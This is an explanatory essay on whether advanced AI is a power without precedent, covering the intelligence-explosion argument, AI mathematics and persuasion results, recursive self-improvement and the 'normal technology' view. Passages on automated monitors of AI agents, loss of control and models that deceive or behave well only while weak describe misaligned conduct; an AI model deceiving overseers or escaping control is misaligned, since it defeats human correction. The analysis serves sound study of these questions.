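# Advanced AI as a power without precedent, and what it asks of institutions

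## What does it mean to call advanced AI a power without precedent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, planning or proving theorems. Some researchers, officials and AI companies expect AI systems to match skilled people at most such work and later far exceed them, and argue that this would be a power no society has governed before. Others see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, that existing institutions can absorb. If AI does resemble those technologies, governments can mostly extend the rules they have, but otherwise some of those rules may fail in ways that extending them would not fix.

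The claim comes from inside the industry as well as from its critics. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three founders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, which nobody had yet built, would be "more powerful than other technologies humanity has had to contend with in the past". They suggested an international inspection agency modeled on the one for nuclear energy. They thought the risks of 2023's AI were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that society's usual approaches were good enough for it.

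### The terms

Human-level AI means AI that does about as well as skilled people at most cognitive work, such as analysis, design or negotiation. Developers more often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superhuman AI, which much of the literature calls superintelligence, far exceeds the best people at most cognitive work. Excelling at one task is not enough, so a pocket calculator comes nowhere near either definition, even though it beats every living person at long division. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) adds to its definition that the machine must also be able to revolutionise technology and the economy in a great many sectors.

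Power is the capacity to bring about outcomes, even when others resist. With AI, that power could belong to the company or state that controls a system or, if people lose control of it, to the system itself. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and habits through which people make and uphold decisions together. Examples include parliaments, courts, safety regulators, peer review and the committee that awards a scientific prize. Bostrom and colleagues understand governance just as broadly, to include the norms and arrangements of technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations as well as the acts of states.

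Oversight is the ability to see what a developer or an AI system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. An institution can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an inspector may have full access to a laboratory but lack the training to interpret what is there, or may understand it but have no legal authority to intervene. The governance gap is the distance between what AI systems can do and what institutions can understand, decide and enforce. It widens when AI systems improve or when a regulator loses its experts.

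### Magnitude, kind and pace

The phrase "a power without precedent" combines three claims that each need their own evidence. The power of advanced AI might be larger than any before it (magnitude), it might be different in nature (kind), or it might arrive faster than societies can adjust (pace).

AI would be a power of unprecedented magnitude if it, or the people commanding it, could build, destroy or compel more than the largest powers on record could. Some predictions that sound unprecedented don't meet this standard. OpenAI's founders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations, but governments already tax and regulate corporations of that size, and occasionally break one up. Bostrom and colleagues go much further and think it plausible that economic growth rates would rise by several orders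 of magnitude. Two orders of magnitude would turn growth of 3 per cent a year into 300 per cent, so the economy would quadruple annually, and no state has ever taxed, planned or legislated under such conditions.

The claim that advanced AI differs in kind from earlier powers concerns what the technology does. A plough or a reactor enlarges what people can do, but people still decide how to use it and invent the next one. Bostrom and colleagues imagine cheap machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, including scientific research and invention. Such machines would supply judgement, which until now has come only from people, and regulators and judges might come to depend on them too. A historian could rebut the claim by finding an earlier power with the same property. The obvious candidates are corporations and armies, which pool the judgement of many people and can outlast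 or overrule any one of them.

Pace is the easiest to measure, at least in principle, because one can compare the time between generations of AI with the time it takes to pass a law or train inspectors. Bostrom and colleagues write of advances "on timescales much shorter than those characteristic of contemporary civilization".

A technology can be unprecedented in size, speed or kind without being unprecedented in the other two. A new kind of machine could spread so slowly that legislatures had decades to respond, while a familiar technology could arrive too quickly for anyone to write rules for it. Each problem also needs a different remedy. A government might need only stronger versions of its existing safeguards to deal with size, but speed requires either quicker institutions or slower development. Novelty of kind is harder to address because the safeguards themselves may rest on a false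 assumption.

### When novelty matters

Every invention is unprecedented in some respect. The first bicycle was, but nobody concluded that existing traffic rules no longer worked. So calling advanced AI unprecedented proves nothing without an explanation of which rules or habits stop working, and why.

For example, traffic law needed almost no change to cover electric cars, because its rules concern speed, lanes and the conduct of drivers, and these all still apply. The electric motor was arguably a greater feat of engineering than the driverless car, but driverless cars are harder to fit into the law because a rule that punishes the driver has nobody to punish.

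In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) distinguished new objects that merely add cases under existing rules from actions so novel that traditional ethics has no precedent for them. He held that modern technology had produced actions of the second kind. On his account, older ethics assumed that the human condition was fixed and that human action had a short reach. Ploughs and fishing nets left the earth and the sea much as they were, so people did not need to protect nature. The good or harm an act did appeared nearby and soon, among people alive at the same time. Ordinary good sense was therefore enough knowledge for acting well, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for remote effects.

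Modern technology, Jonas argued, removes these conditions. Its effects spread across the planet and to future generations, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each new act takes place in a situation that earlier acts have changed, which makes experience a poor guide. People acquire a duty to know the consequences of what they do, but they cannot fully meet it because their ability to predict effects lags behind their technical ability to produce them. In *The Concept of Responsibility*, Jonas later reasoned that technological power has changed the nature and scope of human action, that an ethics must match the powers it governs, and that ethics therefore needs revision. His 1979 book, published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, developed this argument at length and addressed nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering, among other concerns.

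The syllogism is open to an objection, because a rule may apply to cases its makers never imagined. The duty not to injure one's neighbour, for example, now covers a factory that poisons a river. Jonas himself granted that the old duties of justice, charity and honesty still hold in everyday dealings. He was also writing about ethics, so applying his argument to institutions takes a further step, though a small one. A court that assigns blame only after an injury relies on the injury being limited and the culprit being identifiable. If the injury is worldwide and permanent, compensation afterwards is no use to anyone. The claim of novelty depends on whether advanced AI would create such cases or only harder versions of ordinary ones.

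### From Good to Bostrom

The argument that AI in particular would be such a power is older than Jonas's. Irving John Good was a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and the new machine could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

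Good's argument is that this technology differs in kind from earlier ones because it can make its own successors. It would also advance rapidly only if each round of improvement were not so much harder than the last that the process stalled, and if the main limit on progress were clever design rather than electricity, computer chips or time for experiments. Good supported the project, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, lists as wrong. The failed forecast doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason for caution about anyone's timetable.

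The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized Good's argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which focused on the problem raised by Good's proviso, how people could keep control of something far more capable than themselves. In the 2018 paper, he, Dafoe and Flynn asked what superintelligence would mean for public policy, and tried to give an answer that didn't depend on anyone's politics. Let *X* be the weight a person now gives to some aim, such as economic equality, and let *Y* stand for the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. The weight the person should give to the aim in those circumstances is *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). In the simplest case the function adds a fixed amount, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) = *X* + *c*, so everyone, whatever their politics, should care more about the aim than they do now, by the same amount. If the function took a different form for every ideology,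 it would be only a lookup table, and we could learn nothing general from it.

Bostrom and two colleagues believe that some goals, such as avoiding destruction by AI and preventing breakdowns of cooperation between states, should gain weight on nearly any view. This is a more exact version of the idea that old rules stop working, since new circumstances change how far a sensible person would push a policy even though that person's values stay the same. Their analysis is conditional on the arrival of superintelligence, for which they say they do not offer sufficient evidence.

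### How far systems have come: the case of mathematics

Evidence about the assumption has to come from what AI systems can do. Research mathematics is a good place to look because it is highly skilled cognitive work and, unlike most such work, can be checked exactly.

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems with known answers. The hardest are in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of that tier, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 per cent for a successor, GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 per cent for the company's newest model and called the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish between strong models. Epoch AI had corrected errors in the problem set in June, so the questions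 behind the last score were not exactly the same as those behind the earlier ones. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the problems Epoch AI had held back, so for that model at least there is no sign that access helped.

Results in the same month were very different for research questions, which nobody has yet answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) assembled 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the standard catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of an argument. Each model had one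 attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and four other leading models solved none.

Larger budgets and repeated attempts raised Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 in computing, but 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced nothing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon". The low score probably understates mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős question, the unit distance conjecture, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in a later Lean version.

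Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by 29 October mathematicians and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Solving a quarter of the set in two months is fast, but the figure is not a success rate. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce successes and not failures, and that outsiders often do not know how many problems a company tried, what it spent, how far human mathematicians steered the work, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom, who relay his complaints, add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

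The most striking result of the year concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. These zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the hypothesis but had found a lesser result along the way. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

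A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. Their joint statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes four checks. Experts had vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis; dozens of people had compiled the code; two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement; and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof. These checks are strong evidence that the proof is correct, but weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. Alpöge chose the line of attack, though he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me". The Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports his admission that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his own summary of them might make no sense.

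A claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is slightly less secure. In September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof that the equations can break down in finite time, along with a Lean version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, including these two, said the question had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. A team under Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean code and the written paper do not match. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

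Clay's rules are a small example of rules that no longer fit what they govern. Clay considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and has won general acceptance among mathematicians, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. These conditions assume a proof that people publish and read, but Alpöge's is a body of code that no person has read in full. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Martin Bridson, the institute's president, conceding that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". Yet the episode also supports people who expect institutions to adapt, since volunteers with good tools checked 17 million lines in about a day. They could do this because software can verify a proof without anyone understanding it, but no comparable checker exists for whether an AI system is safe to release.

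There is still no general agreement that any current system is human-level. Ability is uneven, even within one company's results. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a technology company's commentary on the launch, points out that in the tables where Astra is nearly perfect on Tier 4, it comes last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions across many subjects. OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is 99.9 per cent, compared with about 63 per cent on the standard set-up of the foundation that runs the test. The Erdős results show how hard it is to place such a system on a human scale. It failed on 66 of 68 problems, but probably few professional mathematicians would have solved even two in three days. On the definition here, a system is human-level if it does about as well as skilled people at most cognitive work. A record in mathematics, however remarkable, cannot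 establish that, because it does not show how the same system would manage a hospital budget or a year-long engineering project, where nobody can check each step by machine.

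## What would set advanced AI apart from earlier technologies?

The claim that advanced AI would differ in kind from earlier technologies rests on five properties that current systems have in part and more advanced ones would have in full. Advanced systems would pursue goals through their own actions, do most of the work that people do, multiply by copying, speed up their own development, and behave in ways that come from training instead of a written design. The claim doesn't depend on whether any system has already reached human level. Each property has a partial precedent, so the argument depends on how far AI would go beyond it and which rule or habit would then stop working.

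### Acting towards a goal

A system pursues a goal, in the sense used here, if it chooses its own steps towards an outcome and changes them when something gets in the way. It does not need wishes or awareness. A homing missile fits this definition better than a thermostat, which barely fits it. The AI version is the agent, a model that software connects to tools such as a web browser and runs in a loop so that it can act, check the result and choose the next step.

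The closest precedent for advanced AI is probably the computer worm. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released one that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. He said he had not intended this, but a court convicted him anyway. The worm only followed instructions Morris had written, whereas someone who gives an AI agent a task specifies the outcome and leaves most of the steps to the agent.

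Courts assume that someone chose a harmful act or should have prevented it, and that the threat of punishment might have deterred that person. They have stretched this assumption before, by holding employers liable for much of what their employees do at work and by making dog owners liable for some bites. Either rule might extend to AI agents. But employers' liability works partly because employees also fear dismissal or prison, and because a manager can supervise a dozen people.

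Anthropic's AI agents make so many decisions that machines, rather than managers, do most of the supervising. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* cites the company's figures for August 2026, when an automated monitor screened more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. A second automated system examined activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a human. These counts don't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones got through.

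### Labour in almost every field

Steam engines, electric motors and computers are the nearest precedents for AI as a substitute for labour, because they took over physical work or calculation in many industries at once. People who lost their jobs could move into work that the machines could not do, much of which required judgement, conversation or invention. Human-level AI could, by definition, do most of that work too.

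This puts pressure on public finances as well as workers. Modern states raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages and tie many pensions and insurance to employment, assuming that most people who lose one kind of job will find another. The pressure would build only as fast as employers adopted the machines, and past technologies often spread slowly.

Research is the most consequential work that AI might take over. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. By contrast, the trends in the paper could multiply the number of AI workers by 25 each year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold annually while the computing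 power available to run models grows about 2.5 times. If AI and human research effort were equal one year and both trends held, total research effort would be about 13 times as large a year later.

More research effort does not guarantee proportionally more discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a large speed-up in mathematics and computer science and a smaller one in particle physics or drug development, where researchers have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. Their estimate also depends on the trends lasting until AI research effort rivals human effort, and nobody can yet confirm that they will.

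### A contest with expert persuaders

Persuasion is a useful test of how far AI can replace people outside mathematics and programming, because it is a social skill with its own professionals and champions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

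In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or one of several leading AI models. They compared the change in each group's ratings with the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

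The human persuaders came from four groups: randomly chosen online workers, the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers, professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the results in percentage points.

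| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

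The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate superhuman rhetorical skill. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner who made more false claims.

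Limits on human time have protected many institutions. A campaign can hold only as many long conversations as its canvassers have time for, and without that limit it becomes harder to treat public agreement as a sign of consent. But the AI's effect on opinion might be much weaker outside the experiment. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people elsewhere may not sit through 14 minutes of argument. The software also blocked copying and pasting, which may have slowed the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinion, or an effect on donations from either the AI or the humans.

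### Copying a trained worker

Printing, and later software, made copying knowledge or instructions very cheap. But a person with all the textbooks still needs years to become a surgeon. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and whoever has the file can run as many copies as the available computers can handle, each with the full skill of the original from the start.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Running continuously, 30,000 agents would work 5.04 million hours a week (30,000 × 168), as many as 126,000 people working 40 hours each.

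Hours worked don't measure output, though, because an agent may spend its time waiting for a program to finish, duplicating another agent's work or producing something that somebody has to throw away. It may also write in a minute what would take a person an hour, so the hours could overstate or understate its output. People still have to check the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code and wants the world to have an AI pause button* reports Anthropic's admission that human review of code has become its bottleneck.

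Many rules use headcount as a rough measure of what an organisation can do, for instance when they exempt small firms. In one future that Anthropic describes, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A regulator that judged such a company by its headcount would underestimate what it could do.

Copying AI models also weakens the assumption that more opinions mean more evidence. Patients seek a second opinion because two doctors with different training and experience are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Two copies of a model have identical training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors. The same fault could appear in thousands of workplaces on the same day.

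### Speeding up its own development

Toolmakers have long used lathes to build better lathes, and engineers use computers to design faster chips. In both cases people have supplied most of the ideas, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine would supply the ideas as well.

A simple model shows when progress would then accelerate. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI, that they do it at a speed proportional to their ability, and that every doubling of the total research effort so far produces *r* doublings of ability. For ability to double once, total effort must grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. The next doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new effort as the last, but the systems, now twice as able, supply it twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the one before, is

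2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>(1−*r*)/*r*</sup>.

If *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. A first doubling of 12 months would be followed by one of 8.5 months and then one of 6, and in the model, ability would become infinite in under three and a half years. That is physically impossible, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to take effect first. If *r* = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows to two years for the second doubling and four for the third, even if AI is doing all of its own research.

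The model assumes that computing power stays fixed and that nothing else, such as data or time for experiments, slows the work. It also treats *r* as constant. Holding computing power fixed may lead the model to underestimate the speed of progress, because a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. Leaving out bottlenecks probably leads it to overestimate that speed. By one estimate, 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, so even cleverer researchers might have to wait for computing power.

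Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build a more realistic version and fit it to data. They point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. For AI, they estimate that the efficiency of algorithms and the resources going into research have each roughly tripled every year. This implies a return to research of about 1, the borderline value for *r* in the simple model. AI does not yet supply all the research effort, however, so they add two more links to the chain. Progress accelerates by itself only if

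return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1.

Each term measures a proportional response, and capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. With the first term at 1 and the third at about 6.5, the middle term must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

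Nobody has measured this directly, but Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough check. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up programmers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Gains of 15 per cent per point would have compounded to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is strengthening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

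Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress might not last. If training a model involves two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the cost, and progress stalls. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at messier work that is harder to check.

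Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of this research AI already does. It rates the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint reports that the figure was under 1 per cent in February, while Reuters gives 1 per cent for March. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work but fully autonomous in none of it. The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages, so the company is assessing its own work.

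The share of work AI does is not the same as how much faster the work gets done. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish only twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its AI research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This is well below the staff's fourfold estimate, though both could be right if individuals speed up more than their projects do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, cites evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that such staff surveys rarely yield well-calibrated answers. It also criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could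 speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

The results of direct comparisons between AI and people are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of research decisions in which the company's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Leading models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

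AI that rapidly improved itself could leave societies too little time to learn from their mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. They quote Robert Kennedy's view that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Rules also require some institutional delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest may help explain why almost a month passed between the trial results for Pfizer's COVID vaccine and the meeting on its authorisation. A legislature could shorten that notice period, but other delays would remain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes*, Anthropic accepts that even self-improving AI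 could not find out what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, or hold an election earlier than the constitution allows.

### Behaviour that comes from training

Programmers write conventional software line by line, so when it goes wrong they can usually find the line responsible. AI developers instead choose the training data, the training method and how to score the results, and a computer then adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well. Developers can inspect every number and still not know how the model will behave in a new situation.

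People have long relied on things they could not explain. Dog breeders selected for temperament without knowing genetics, and doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered its main mechanism. Drug regulators test a medicine on patients and do not require a complete explanation of how it works. But a drug has a limited set of uses, which a trial can cover reasonably well. A general AI model may be used for tasks that nobody considered when testing it, and an AI agent can take actions to carry them out.

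In the persuasion study, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues had to manage even the length of the models' messages by measuring and correcting it. They wanted the messages to average 51 words, to compare AI with the debaters at equal length. They put this target in the instructions, but the models followed it only loosely, some writing too much and others too little. The researchers then reset each model's target every day to (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*), where *E* is the desired average, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the fraction of messages already collected. A model that had averaged 60 words halfway through would get a target of 42. The final average was 55 words.

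Accuracy was harder to control. Although the models had the same strategy for changing opinions, some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A developer can retrain a model to reduce false claims, but then has to test it again to find out what else has changed.

The law on defective products usually presumes more control over a design than AI developers have. In many American courts, someone alleging a design defect must show that a safer alternative design was available. An engineer can point to the part of a ladder or braking system that should have been different, but an expert examining a trained model might be able to show only that another training run would probably have produced a better-behaved one, and perhaps only after doing the run. Researchers are trying to trace behaviour to structures inside models, which could eventually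 make such cases easier. Until they can do so reliably, regulators will have to depend mainly on tests, which cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

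## Is AI only another general-purpose technology?

Someone could accept that AI pursues goals, is easy to copy and behaves in ways nobody designed, and still expect society to absorb it much as it absorbed electricity. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used in almost every industry and keeps leading to further inventions. The best-known case for treating AI the same way is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

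In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that today's AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They conclude that governments should treat it as they have treated other powerful technologies, and avoid drastic measures designed for a machine that might escape control. They present their forecast as the median outcome, not a certainty, and leave military AI out of the analysis.

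Many readers took "normal" to mean minor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) replies that the original essay compared AI with electricity in its second sentence, and that powerful technologies usually have social effects nobody foresees. It says "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had conveyed what the essay was arguing against. The guide restates the thesis as a claim that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from any effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. A new model's capabilities, whether spectacular or disappointing, are therefore not evidence for or against the thesis.

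### From a capable model to a changed economy

AI advances begin with methods, such as a new way of training models. Companies turn these methods into applications, or usable products, which people and organisations then adopt. Each step has its own pace. The program AlphaZero took a few hours to learn to play chess better than any person, because it could play against itself and lose without harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could handle harder roads and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because a car cannot safely learn by crashing.

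Errors that tests miss also slow the spread of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is useless for warning a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal-risk scores, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical techniques.

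Adoption takes longest when organisations have to rearrange themselves. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone, which saved them little. They made large gains only after they realised that electricity could power a machine wherever it stood, and rebuilt their factories around the production line. They then had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

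Early use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, fits this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40 per cent of American adults were using it in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about a quarter more productive while they used it.

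### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" confuses the argument. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People owe most of their power to tools and accumulated knowledge. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate, although their brains differ little from those of their distant ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable. On this view, the comparison that matters is between AI acting alone and people working with AI.

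In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect few other tasks to be like that, because few reward sheer speed of calculation and many involve chance that no amount of intelligence removes. They make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

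In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat experts at changing opinions and raising donations. These results are evidence against the latter prediction but do not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this sort, because people often give to charity willingly and the stakes are small. The reason for the AI's lead is harder to reconcile with their view. It wrote more, and faster, than people can, and they had expected that human limitation to matter in few tasks.

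### Control without alignment

The usual fear is that AI becomes more capable, gains power as a result, and then escapes control. Many people who fear this doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, and concentrate instead on alignment, making a system's behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by limiting how much power any system gets.

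Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose for controlling AI come from ordinary engineering. Auditors can test a system before and after its release, and a circuit breaker can halt it when it crosses a safety limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible. None of these methods requires a person to approve every decision, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect such approval to become rubber-stamping. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI, as many factory jobs now consist of running machines.

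"AI as Normal Technology" gives a separate reason for not relying on alignment to prevent misuse. A model that drafts a persuasive email cannot distinguish a user who is selling shoes from one who is trying to steal a password. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training can catch the fraud whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is above zero. They argue that organisations extend trust by degrees. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This assumes that conduct in small matters predicts conduct in large ones, which would not be true of a system that behaved well only while it was weak. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already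 seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage, partly because developers can examine a model's internals. So far, though, developers understand only a little of what they find there.

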